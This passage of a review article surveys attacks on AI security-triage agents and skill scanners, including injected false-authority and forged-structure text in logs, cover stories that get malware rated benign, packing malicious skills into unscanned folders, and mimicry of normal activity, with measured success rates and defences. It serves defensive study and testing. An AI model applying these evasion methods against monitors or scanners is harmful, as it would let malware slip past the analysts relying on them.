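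When the model had to recommend a response, forged structure succeeded in 39% of cases and false authority in 34%. An injection counted as successful if the model recommended no action on a real attack or discouraged escalating it. Override commands had some effect outside classification, with success rates reaching 7% for summaries and 9% for recommendations without defences.

### What the defences did

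The simplest defence, structured prompting, puts each log field between labelled tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The sanitised version adds a filter that replaces likely injection phrases before they reach the model. The constrained version keeps the tags and the warning but, instead of filtering, restricts the model's output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

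An attacker would choose whichever kind of text works best, so the table shows the success rate of the most effective text against each defence.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (false authority) | 96% (forged structure) | 39% (forged structure) |
| Structured | 17% (forged structure) | 75% (forged structure) | 37% (forged structure) |
| Sanitised | 22% (both equally) | 35% (false authority) | 21% (false authority) |
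| Constrained | 33% (false authority) | 38% (forged structure) | 20% (false authority) |

Structured prompting worked well for labels but did little for recommendations. Tags and a warning seem particularly weak against forged structure, perhaps because the planted text imitates the kind of markers the defence relies on.

The more elaborate defences sometimes did worse than the simple one. In classification, structured prompting cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15%. The rate was 22% with the filter added and 33% with constrained output. The difference between 15% and 22% is within the paper's margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, but the difference between 15% and 33% (18 entries against 40) is too large to be explained by it. The pattern for false authority was similar in recommendations, with rates of 11% for structured prompting, 21% for the filter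 and 20% for constrained output.

Pandey and Bhujang argue that constrained output comes too late, after the model has already read the false claim, and that a forced choice then pushes more decisions towards benign. The timing explains why the constraint might not help, but not why it would hurt. The forced choice could explain the harm, since a model that can't express doubt has to pick a side. But the paper calls the choice binary, while its description of the defence includes a third label, "suspicious", so the cause remains uncertain.

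Across all tasks and all kinds of text, the paper's attacks succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average with no defence, 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. Half of those attacks were override commands and encoded-looking text, which rarely worked even with no defence. The other half, false authority and forged structure, succeeded in 50.5% of cases with no defence, 33.2% with structured prompting, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with constrained output. A buyer who compared only the overall averages would underestimate the risk from these attacks and rank constrained output above the filter, which did slightly better against them.

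The filter's results may also overstate how well it works, because the same people wrote the filter and the attacks. An attacker who used software to search for wording that gets past the filter might do much better.

The evidence for these defences has two more gaps. No condition combines the filter with constrained output, although a real product could easily use both. The paper also reports no false-positive rates, even though it included 80 harmless entries per condition to expose defences that flag everything as malicious.

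Pandey and Bhujang also recommend measures that they didn't test. The system could show the model which fields an outsider wrote, and require the model to cite specific fields in support of any benign verdict. It could also forbid the model from recommending inaction unless software can check the evidence. These are sensible ideas for a SOC, because they make a benign verdict depend on something other than the attacker's words.

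### A simulated analyst that got it wrong

Calling a commercial model thousands of times costs money, and the model's behaviour can change between versions. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator, which avoids both problems. It imitates a language model's decisions using success rates calibrated to earlier research on prompt injection. They compared it with gpt-4o-mini in all 48 conditions.

The simulator predicted that 92% of override commands would succeed against an undefended classifier, but the real figure was 0%. Its predictions were based on older studies, which had found such commands very effective. The simulator was much more accurate for forged structure in undefended summaries, where it predicted 95% and the real figure was 96%, but it underestimated how often that attack would succeed against defended summaries.

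The simulator's predictions correlated with the real results at 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its label predictions were off by an average of 30 percentage points. A team that relied on the simulator would have focused on blocking override commands, which the model already resisted.

This was only one simulator, and a better one might come closer, but any simulator of this kind predicts how a new model will behave from how old models behaved. The real results may not carry over to new models either. Pandey and Bhujang describe theirs as a snapshot of one model at one time, and nobody seems to have repeated the 48 conditions on a newer one. Anyone who now assumes that override commands are harmless and false authority is the main danger is predicting their own agent's behavior from that of gpt-4o-mini.

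### Building a test for planted text

A vulnerable agent could pass a test made up only of override commands. In classification, undefended gpt-4o-mini would get a perfect score on such a test, although false claims of authority make it miss 68% of attacks. The text in the Skynet sample was also an override command, so o3 and GPT-4.1 ignoring it is only weak evidence of how they would handle a forged verdict or a false claim that a colleague had already cleared the file. A test should include several examples of each kind and report the results separately. Cover stories, which contain no command, need their own tests.

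The test also has to score everything the agent writes that a person or another part of the system later relies on. An agent might label an alert correctly but give the analyst a summary that leaves out the attack. Planted text could also corrupt one of the short summaries that the planning model in Tsegai and colleagues' agent relies on. The model could then reach its final verdict with no information about the attack, and the tester would see a wrong label without seeing why. Nobody has measured how often this happens, since Pandey and Bhujang tested single answers and left out agents that search for evidence. They expect such agents to be more exposed.

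Each altered attack needs a control version without the planted text. The agent should analyse both versions several times, because its answers may vary between runs. If it detects the attack in the control but misses it in the altered version, the planted text is the likely cause. If it refuses to analyse either version, the planted text probably isn't the cause, but the refusal is still a problem. For context flooding, it also helps to include a file padded with the same amount of varied, meaningless text, to show whether the agent can handle long files or has only learned to delete repeated phrases.

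Finally, some of the harmless cases should contain text addressed to AI analysts. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, only malicious entries did, so a detector could have scored perfectly by looking for the planted text alone. Cohen rightly recommends treating such text as a warning sign, but security researchers also publish samples of it, developers write test files that contain it, and companies' own testers put it in their logs. An agent that flags all of these as attacks may be detecting only the planted text, in which case an attacker could evade it by leaving the text out.

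## False explanations that make malicious files look legitimate

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by supplying a false explanation for a file's suspicious features. Like spyware, some security products that watch for intruders monitor the keyboard, capture the screen and start again whenever the computer restarts. If the attacker adds text describing a malicious file as part of such a product, a language model may identify every suspicious feature and still classify the file as benign.

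False explanations differ from obfuscation, in which the attacker scrambles or encrypts a program so that analysis tools can't read the suspicious parts. A better tool can defeat obfuscation by recovering the hidden code, but it doesn't help against a false explanation, because it extracts the explanation along with everything else. Developers can train a model to refuse commands planted in a file, since the model should never take orders from a file it is analyzing, but they can't train it to ignore descriptions, because product names and version numbers help identify ordinary software.

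Real malware already contains crude versions of these explanations. The FRUITSHELL comment labels the script harmless but doesn't explain any of its behaviour. Other malware authors still try to stop the model outright. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a Mac backdoor that uses 38 fake system messages to do this.

### A false identity for Windows malware

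*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a more complete story works, using 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. Ordinary software extracts details from each program, such as the system functions it can call, its readable text and its metadata. The model receives only these details, not the program itself, and gives a verdict of benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence level and a short explanation.

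Choi and colleagues then added to each program a small block of data that never runs. In it, they claimed that the program belongs to a security product and gave innocent reasons for behaviour that analysts usually find suspicious. They also changed some of the metadata to match. They left the list of system functions alone, so the model received the same suspicious evidence as before, plus the innocent explanation. They argue that the malware would still work because they didn't change its executable code, but they didn't run the altered files to check.

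Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the 50 original files malicious. After the researchers added the false explanation to those 35, it rated 30 of them benign and 4 malicious. When they planted override commands in the same 35 files instead, it rated none of them benign, so adding text was not enough by itself to get a benign rating.

Even before the attack, Gemini failed to rate 15 of the 50 malware files malicious. If its verdicts on those 15 stayed the same, the attack cut the share it rated malicious from 70% to 8%.

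The content of the story made a large difference when Choi and colleagues tested three kinds on Gemini without the extra metadata changes. A generic claim that the file was an academic sample changed Gemini's verdict to benign for 14 of the 35 files, and a claim that it was part of an authorised security test did so for 18. The security-product story changed 29 verdicts, one fewer than the full attack, so the story itself seems to account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of the program's behaviour each story explains. An authorised test gives the program permission to behave suspiciously, but a security product needs many of the same functions to do its job.

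The changes also hid some files from Windows Defender, an ordinary antivirus program. It detected 39 of the 50 original files but missed 10 of those 39 after they were altered. Defender doesn't interpret the false explanation, but the added data and metadata changed file features that its rules check. Older detectors are therefore a less reliable backup when a false explanation misleads a model than when the model refuses to analyse a file.

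### Benign verdicts and downgrades

Choi and colleagues report three measures, including two success rates for attacks on files originally rated malicious. The strict success rate is the share of these files that are rated benign under attack. It equals the evasion rate if only a benign verdict counts as a miss. The soft success rate is the share that receive any verdict other than malicious.

The mean tier shift measures how far verdicts fall on average. Malicious counts as 3, suspicious as 2, unknown as 1 and benign as 0. Unknown ranks below suspicious because it prompts no immediate action. For Gemini, 30 Windows files fell three steps and one fell a single step, a total of 91 steps over 35 files, or 2.60 per file. The measure treats every step as equally important, though they probably aren't in a real SOC.

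| Files | Model | Strict success rate | Soft success rate | Mean tier shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | 2.60 |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | 0.80 |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | 0.43 |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 45.0% | 1.25 |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 7.5% | 0.10 |

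GPT and Claude never called a Windows file benign, although with only 35 files the true rate of benign verdicts could be as high as about 8%. GPT still gave 25 non-malicious verdicts and Claude gave 15. The tier shifts imply that GPT rated 22 files suspicious and 3 unknown, while all 15 of Claude's were suspicious. This helps an attacker little if the SOC's analysts check every suspicious file promptly, but if they work through the files rated malicious first, the malware may have hours longer to run.

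When Claude kept its verdict that a file was malicious, it often used the story as evidence against the file. It wrote that genuine products rarely contain text justifying them to analysts, and it compared the program's functions with what the claimed product would need. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and the other two models from 2026, so the gap may reflect the models' ages rather than a difference between companies. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models from any of the three companies.

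The models' stated confidence also fell, even where the verdict stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's fell by about 0.07 and Claude's by about 0.02. Both drops are statistically significant, but a drop of 0.02 seems unlikely to change what an analyst does.

The attack was much weaker on Linux, where the team adapted the story to a Linux security product. Many of the Linux files looked like malware for hijacking routers and other small devices, and a security product wouldn't look like that. Choi and colleagues see this as evidence that a story has to fit the program. They may be right, but the operating system, the types of malware and the wording of the story all changed together. The low rates are also weak evidence of how Linux malware would fare with a different story.

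The Linux percentages are also hard to interpret because they are shares of all 40 files, and the paper doesn't give the models' verdicts on the unaltered versions. Gemini called 16 of the altered files benign, but it might have called some of them benign without the alterations. If it originally rated only some of the 40 malicious, the alterations could have succeeded on more than 40% of those.

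### How many of the downgrades are real

For the Windows test, Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts and used the same 35 to score all three models. If GPT had rated one of these files suspicious from the start, it still counts as a downgrade in the soft success rate.

The paper doesn't list GPT's and Claude's original verdicts, but its confidence analysis gives how many files kept the same verdict. GPT rated nine files suspicious both before and after the attack, and Claude did so for one. So at most 9 of GPT's 25 apparent downgrades, and 1 of Claude's 15, are files that stayed suspicious. If all of these files are among the 35, and each model originally rated the rest malicious, the attack downgraded 16 of 26 files for GPT (62%) and 14 of 34 for Claude (41%). These rates are lower than the published ones but still high.

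This correction is approximate. The same table includes one file that Gemini rated suspicious both times. That file can't be among the 35 that Gemini had rated malicious, so the table may cover other files too. It also leaves out any file that GPT moved from suspicious to unknown.

Random variation may matter more. Each model judged each version of a file only once, so any random change of verdict on a file first judged malicious looks like a successful downgrade. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a separate study by the first author of *ALIBI*, ran three other models ten times each on the same 15 malicious Windows files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on only 5 of them, GLM-5.2 on 6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 13. Such variation can't explain Gemini's 30 benign verdicts, since the files with override commands produced none. There is no such comparison for GPT and Claude.

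The test also gives the attacker only one attempt per file, with a story fixed in advance. Choi and colleagues revised the style of the explanations during development, after seeing how models reacted to an earlier version, but they didn't revise the story for files on which it failed. The zero benign verdicts from GPT and Claude therefore apply only to this story, and an attacker who kept adjusting it might do better. In an unrelated paper also named *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report success rates above 90% for false safety comments that an attacker revises using the detector's feedback. They tested four tools that look for vulnerabilities in source code, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

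### Warning the model

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the model's instructions. Choi and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 35 altered Windows files with and without a warning that attackers control a file's text and metadata, and that any claims a file contains about itself need verification. The warning didn't mention cover stories.

The warning cut benign verdicts from 29 to 15 (82.9% to 42.9%) and all non-malicious verdicts from 31 to 22 (88.6% to 62.9%). It didn't change any file's verdict to benign. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but an attacker would still get a benign verdict on more than two in five of these files.

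The team tested only malicious files, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Genuine security products have many of the same suspicious functions and similar descriptions, so a warning that makes Gemini discount such descriptions might also make it flag the real products.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on finding vulnerabilities in source code. They kept the code the same and changed only the context, such as whether its author was described as a senior security engineer or a junior developer. The context changed how willing the models were to flag code, but by nearly the same amount for vulnerable and safe code, so a model could become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart.

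Reassuring context can also mislead models without containing a command. In a simulated code-review system, Shahriar and colleagues forged details about a code change and invented an earlier scan report. The models then missed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected, and telling them to ignore the context didn't prevent this. Shahriar and colleagues also cite research in which recent models resisted misleading comments in the code. That seems to conflict with the attack success rates above 90% that Wu and Nita-Rotaru report, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested older and smaller models, which may explain the difference.

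### Separating facts from claims

Choi and colleagues conclude that software should check a file's claims before the model reads them. Text in a file can falsely say that a company signed it, but software can check the digital signature to confirm who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The software could also compare the signer with the vendor named in the file, and the file's size and version with those of the real product. It would then label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model wouldn't have to guess whether the claims were true.

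Rogue Authority's *A backdoor with a manual for AI* (2026), an analysis by Claude Opus 5.5, describes a file that such a check could catch. The file had the name and version details of a Trend Micro browser component, but its signature belonged to NeuroCheck, an unrelated German company. Software can spot that mismatch without understanding what the program does. According to the analysis, a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious files) reported no threats.

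A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't prove that the program is harmless. BGR's *New Windows Malware Impersonates Everyday Apps To Infect Your Computer* describes malware with an Extended Validation certificate, which requires stricter checks on the company applying for it. But many harmless open-source tools are unsigned, so an agent that treated every unverified claim as a sign of malware would raise many false alarms. A missing signature is more suspicious in a file supposedly from a large security company, because such companies normally sign their products.

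Choi and colleagues recommend these checks but didn't build them, so it is unknown how many of the 15 files that Gemini still called benign the checks would catch, or how many harmless files they would wrongly flag as suspicious.

### One claim repeated by several tools

An agent may run several tools on the same program, and each can report the same planted text in a different format. The agent may then mistake these copies of one claim for independent evidence. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this kind of error "representation confusion", in which the tools extract the text correctly but the agent gives it more weight or authority than it deserves.

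Santos-Grueiro tested possible remedies on synthetic, harmless programs, using GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models drafted reports that cited their evidence, and a rule outside the model decided whether the evidence was enough to confirm each claim. A rule that counted every record separately confirmed a planted false claim in 23 of 40 drafts. A rule that counted all records from the same place in the program as one never confirmed it. Both rules confirmed all 40 true claims in a matching set. Santos-Grueiro applied both rules to the same drafts, so the improvement came from the counting, not from different model answers.

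A second experiment used output from three real analysis tools: Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. When the models saw all three tools' results together, counting each record separately confirmed all 32 false claims. Grouping the records by origin confirmed none of them and again kept every true claim. In half of these cases, the records came from different places in the program, so the software also had to trace them back to a shared source. When the models saw one tool's results at a time, neither rule confirmed any false claims. Adding tools can therefore make an agent easier to fool if it counts repeated evidence as independent confirmation.

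The rule didn't control the free text in the models' drafts, which repeated the rejected false claim in all 32 cases. Santos-Grueiro fixed this with software that builds the final report only from checked claims. Without it, an analyst could still have read the false claim in the summary, a problem similar to the spoiled summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's study.

These results are only indirect evidence about disguised malware. In the tool experiment, the text falsely claimed that harmless programs had certain capabilities, whereas a malware author wants to make real capabilities seem harmless. A cover story can also consist of several pieces of text in different places, such as a company name, a product name and an explanation. A rule that groups records only by location would count these as separate sources. To stop them from supporting one another, the software would have to treat everything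 the file's author wrote as a single source.

Santos-Grueiro also tested planted instructions, and the results resemble those for the warning to Gemini. Marking text from the file as data reduced the number of cases in which the models proposed unsafe actions from 35 of 40 to 15 of 40. A permission check outside the model then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. Such a check can't simply block benign verdicts, because a triage agent has to be able to give them.

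### Leaving the verdict to a formula

Another option is to have the model list its observations and let a formula decide the verdict. Choi tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them harmless. The model assigns each observation a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The formula turns these into points, adds them up and compares the total with fixed thresholds. For example, a sign that the program survives a restart is worth 3 points at the highest severity.

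The formula was less accurate than asking the same model directly for a verdict. The gap ranged from 3.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 20.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the direct verdict was also more accurate with GLM-5.2, Gemma4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-397B. But the formula lets developers see how each observation affected the verdict and change the rules without running the model again.

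This isn't evidence against separating facts from claims, because the model made the observations itself and no software verified them. In some runs, the model later labeled each observation as supported or unsupported, but the formula didn't use the labels. The formula also subtracts points for signs of harmlessness, such as a known publisher, so a false identity that the model believed would lower the score directly.

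Choi also compared several kinds of manipulation on the same 182 files, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2. Here, a suspicious verdict counted as a detection. With direct verdicts, removing important indicators from the evidence lowered the detection rate by 10.0 percentage points. Adding benign-looking material lowered it by 4.4 points, and planted instructions made no clear difference. With the formula, removing indicators lowered the rate by 29.2 points.

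The loss of 4.4 points is much smaller than the effect in *ALIBI*, where the verdicts on 30 of 35 files changed to benign. But the two experiments used different models, and Choi's benign-looking material didn't necessarily explain the program's behaviour. Choi also edited the extracted evidence rather than the files, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make the same changes in working malware.

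Gemini 2.5 Flash had one serious failure that the averages don't show. With planted instructions and the formula, it stopped flagging 28 of the 44 malicious files it had flagged before. GLM-5.2 still flagged all 64 of its files, and Gemma4-31B stopped flagging 5 of its 75. Commands that fail on most models can therefore still work on a particular combination of model and software.

The models may have scored well in this study without understanding what the programs do. A simple classifier trained on the same collection used only five features, including file size, processor type and whether the file had a signature. It reached 93.6% balanced accuracy on Windows files (the average of its accuracy on malicious and harmless files), while the six language models averaged 92.4% when they gave direct verdicts. Choi also notes that product and publisher names remained in the evidence, so the models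 may have recognised some software by name.

Trusting those names often works in an ordinary test, because most harmless files have accurate descriptions. A test for false explanations should therefore include malware that is described as a security product, alongside genuine security products with similar functions and descriptions. An agent will then miss the malware if it trusts every description and flag the real products if it trusts none.

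## Attacks hidden in unread files and in normal activity

Attackers can also get past an agent by putting the harmful part in files the agent never reads or by making an intrusion look like normal activity. Neither method requires persuading the agent of anything.

### How evidence goes unread

Developers deliberately withhold some files from the model because reading every file costs time and money, and some files mostly produce false alarms. The software around the model therefore skips certain folders and file types, ignores very large files, or passes on only the first part of a long one. Context flooding forces this kind of omission, but an attacker who already knows what the software leaves out can put the harmful part there without flooding the context.

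An agent that reads logs is often limited by the time range it searches. Suppose the intruder from the WordPress example steals a password today and first uses it six weeks later. If the agent searches only the day around each alert, it sees a web-server error in one investigation and a normal-looking login in the other. Searching all six weeks may not help much, because the software can easily drop a successful login when it shortens the results.

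Files are simpler to study than months of logs, and scanners of agent skills are a good test case. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, loads to learn a new task. Its main instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. Strangers can publish skills on public marketplaces, and the scripts run with the agent's access to the user's files and passwords. A scanner checks a skill before installation and decides whether to block it.

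In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine of these scanners and found that all nine leave something unread. Eight skip at least one folder, usually one meant for version history, build output or documentation. Eight read only certain file types, and two of those read only SKILL.md. The ninth, Cisco's scanner, reads most file types but skips binary files. Some scanners also have a size limit, or give their language model only part of the package.

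The agent that later uses the skill has none of these limits, so it can run a script from a folder the scanner skipped if the instructions call for it.

### Eight scanners before and after disguise

Ji and colleagues tested two ways to disguise a malicious skill from a scanner. Rewriting leaves most of the skill in place but changes or separates the details that the scanner's rules match. It also moves the remaining suspicious instructions out of the text that the scanner's model reads. Packing hides the whole original skill behind a harmless-looking cover, in a place the scanner doesn't inspect, and the agent restores it on first use. The attacker can read the scanner's source code and rescan the skill after each change.

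The team collected 1,613 malicious skills from the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent. Six scanners that rely mainly on fixed rules checked all of them. Cisco's scanner and Nova, which both used a language model, checked a random 100 because their scans cost more. The paper's "bypass rate" counts only skills that the scanner flagged in their original form, so it matches the evasion rate as long as the altered skills still do harm. For Cisco and Nova, a skill passes if it has no finding rated high or critical, so some of the skills counted as successes may still have been flagged at a lower rating.

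Packing got at least 96% of flagged skills past each of the six rule-based scanners and over 90% past Cisco and Nova. Rewriting got 96% past Cisco and more than 80% past most of the rule-based scanners, but only 68% past one of them, Vigile. On Nova, rewriting removed only 46% of the findings.

The figures for Cisco rest on few cases, because its scanner raised only 26 to 44 serious findings on the sample of 100 before any disguise, depending on the comparison. The team surveyed nine scanners but left out of the results the only one that relies entirely on a language model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against matching patterns in files, but weaker evidence about models that judge a whole package.

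### Running the package in isolation

A disguised skill still has to do something harmful eventually, so Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, a system that runs the skill and observes what happens. A coding agent based on a DeepSeek model uses the skill on an isolated machine. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, the system supplies a marker instead of the real contents. Software beneath the agent records file access, which programs run and network connections, and can follow the marked data even after a script encodes it.

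The system flags a skill if it sends marked data to an unapproved address, writes outside its permitted folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill unpacks new instructions, the system has the agent carry those out too. The agent's opinion of the skill does not affect the verdict.

The team compared this system with Cisco's scanner and with a simple agent, also running on DeepSeek, that was only asked whether the skill was malicious. The detection rates in the table are for 622 real malicious skills. The false-positive rates come from a separate set with 50 harmless skills in each form.

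| Detector | Detected: original | Detected: rewritten | Detected: packed | False positives: original | False positives: rewritten | False positives: packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Simple agent | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 0% | 4% | 38% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

On the original skills, Cisco's scanner looks like the best of the three. After either disguise, it misses about nine in ten.

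Rewriting barely reduced the simple agent's detection, but the team had tuned the rewriting against Cisco's scanner. An attacker who tuned it against the agent might do much better. Packing lowered the agent's detection of the real skills but raised it from 55% to 79% on a separate set of 150 synthetic attacks. The agent also flagged 38% of harmless packed skills, but none of the same skills unpacked, so much of that gain probably came from the agent reacting to the packing itself. A company might reasonably block all packed skills, but some legitimate ones contain encoded data too.

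SkillDetonate's results depend on following the skill through each stage. When the researchers stopped it from carrying out newly unpacked instructions, it detected only 30% of packed synthetic attacks, down from 95%. When it didn't track the marked data, its average false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

The 622 skills came from a set of 703, after the team removed 81 whose harmful effect it couldn't reproduce on a single Linux machine. This selection favoured SkillDetonate. If it had missed all 81, its detection rate on original skills would be about 78% rather than 88%.

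Most of the sandbox's misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it. A model that is better at refusing harmful instructions could therefore make the sandbox worse at detecting them. The sandbox missed other skills because they needed a server or an account that the test machine lacked. A skill could also check whether it is in a sandbox and avoid malicious actions there, which Ji and colleagues discuss but didn't test. Each run took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner, so the method is better suited to checking skills before installation than to monitoring them constantly.

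### What scanners do with ordinary skills

Some malicious skills get past scanners even though they weren't designed to evade them. In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) mainly studied skill routers, the software that chooses which skill an agent should use for a task. They also tested two scanners, Cisco's scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 32 malicious packages. They had tuned 24 of the packages to get the router to choose them, but none to evade a scanner.

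With fixed rules alone, neither scanner flagged any of the 32. Adding a language model helped, though the choice of model made a large difference:

| Scanner and model | Flagged, of the 24 tuned for routers | False-positive rate on 2,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 4.20% |
| Cisco with Qwen3.8-27B | 18 | 2.40% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 8.10% |
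| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3.15% |

All the packages carried the same harmful action, so the test is closer to one attack presented in many ways than to 32 separate attacks. A different harmful action could change the ranking.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports far more false alarms. On a test set of 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, Cisco's scanner with the small model Qwen3 8B detected 68 of the malicious skills (85%). It also flagged 40 of the harmless ones (67%), so a flag gives the user very little information about whether a skill is malicious. Without the model, the scanner detected more malicious skills (73) and flagged fewer harmless ones (33).

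The same product had a false-positive rate of about 3% in one study and 67% in another, probably in large part because the studies used different decision rules. Najjar and colleagues counted only high and critical findings. Truong-Le and colleagues used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict when the model was on, and counted any alert, regardless of severity, when it was off. The studies also used different models, scanner versions and harmless skills. Most of the harmless skills in the second collection came from a public list, and the researchers didn't check them independently, so a few may not be harmless.

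Truong-Le and colleagues also built their own detector, in which Qwen3.5 122B weighs the evidence and Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox. They compared versions that received different evidence:

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills detected, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule-based alerts | 28 | 3 |
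| Contents and sandbox results | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Sandbox results helped most, which agrees with Ji and colleagues' findings. Adding only the rule-based alerts almost halved the number of malicious skills detected. The paper doesn't explain why, but the model may have taken a lack of serious alerts as a sign of safety. Tsegai and colleagues found that triage agents treated empty searches in a similar way.

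Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test any skills built to evade their detector, so its detection rate of 68 out of 80 doesn't measure how well it detects evasive attacks. None of the three studies used a commercial model newer than GPT-5.4 to judge the skills.

### Mimicry before language models

The history of hiding in normal activity shows how a detector can look sound until someone designs an attack for it.

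*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors that learn how a program normally behaves. They record system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. While learning, the detector stores every sequence of six consecutive calls it observes. Afterwards, it counts the sequences it hasn't stored. If a mail program changes the password file, opens a network connection and starts a new process, many of the sequences will be new.

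In a mimicry attack, an intruder who controls a program makes it produce only sequences of system calls that the detector accepts, with the harmful calls among them. Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works and can estimate from similar machines which sequences it accepts as normal. Almost any system call can serve as harmless padding, so the intruder has many acceptable sequences to choose from. Wagner and Soto changed an existing attack until pH, a detector that checks system call sequences, no longer detected it.

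The detector also ignored the details of each call. It treated opening a shared library and opening the password file as the same event, although the first is routine and the second may be an attack. This made mimicry easier, because those details would have exposed it.

Later detectors tried to keep more context by using provenance graphs, which link programs, files and network connections through the events between them. An investigator can trace a path from a browser to the file it downloaded, then to the program the file started and the server that program contacted. Detectors learn what normal graphs look like and flag those that differ.

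In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tried to evade five such detectors by surrounding each attack with activity modelled on normal processes, leaving the attack itself unchanged. They evaded every detector every time on over 100 attack graphs. They also adapted the method to live attacks and evaded several detectors working together.

The graphs contained the missing context, but the detectors compressed them before making a decision. StreamSpot, for example, replaces the names of files and programs with general types such as "file" and "process".

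Goyal and colleagues also ran a general-purpose attack tool based on reinforcement learning against StreamSpot for seven days, and it never succeeded. A tester relying on that tool would have called StreamSpot robust, although attacks designed around StreamSpot's weaknesses always worked.

None of this directly measures today's agents. A language model can use the file names and command details that StreamSpot discards, and it may recognize a browser opening a password file as suspicious. But it has no information about what is normal at a particular company unless someone provides it, and the software around it also shortens the evidence it receives.

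### Mimicry against newer detectors

There is little evidence on language-model detectors. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes SHIELD, which uses a language model to find intrusions in a computer's activity records. Its developers added up to 4,000 fake events to a DARPA recording to make malicious and harmless items look alike. SHIELD's correct detections fell from 15 to 14, and its false positives rose from zero to three.

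This is encouraging, but 15 detections are very few. Even if they were independent, losing one of them would be compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 28%. The fake events were also designed to target how a graph detector summarises its data, rather than to give a language model a believable picture of someone's working day.

*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a system that combines a trained graph detector with several AI agents that investigate what it finds. Its developers ran the released attack code from Goyal and colleagues on the same DARPA recording and report that detection remained stable. They attribute this to the detector learning what each kind of program normally does, so that borrowed activity makes a program more suspicious if it doesn't fit. This is a sensible defence against that code, but the test doesn't include an attacker who knows about the defence and borrows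 activity that does fit. The test also measures the graph detector more than the language-model agents.

Neither test includes an intruder who uses legitimate administration tools, which may be the hardest form of mimicry for a SOC to detect. An administrator and an intruder with a stolen password can both use software already on the network to open a remote session, run a script on a server and copy files from it. Without a strange program name or a known malicious file to look for, the agent has to work out whether this person had a reason to do this job on this machine at this time. Results on fake events in a graph are weak evidence of how well it would do that.

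### Auditing what the agent reads

Testers can find the places an agent doesn't read by running a coverage audit, which doesn't require a convincing attack. They put a unique, harmless piece of text in every kind of place the agent might encounter, then check which pieces reach the model. For a file scanner, that means each folder and file type, files of different sizes, and the beginning, middle and end of long files. For a log agent, it means test events from every log source, at times ranging from minutes to months from the alert.

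As with planted text, the tester should check the model's exact input as well as its verdict. If a test event is missing from that input, the tester can find out whether the agent failed to search for it, the search tool cut it off, or a summary dropped it.

Much of this work is routine. Skipped folders and size limits are set by fixed rules in ordinary software, so a tester can check every rule and repeat the check after each update. The model's own choices about what to search are less predictable, so the tester needs to run realistic cases repeatedly.

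An audit can show which parts of a package an agent doesn't read, but some parts have to stay unread because reading everything would take too many resources. The agent should list what it didn't examine and avoid calling the whole package benign. Ji and colleagues consider refusing skills with unreadable data in skipped folders, but note that this would also block legitimate files.

Even when the model reads a malicious file, it may not understand what the file does. A packed skill can store its harmful instructions as a block of encoded data, which can't be read as instructions until the agent unpacks it. Auditing the files before installation therefore has to be combined with a test that runs them.

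### Testing mimicry with realistic work

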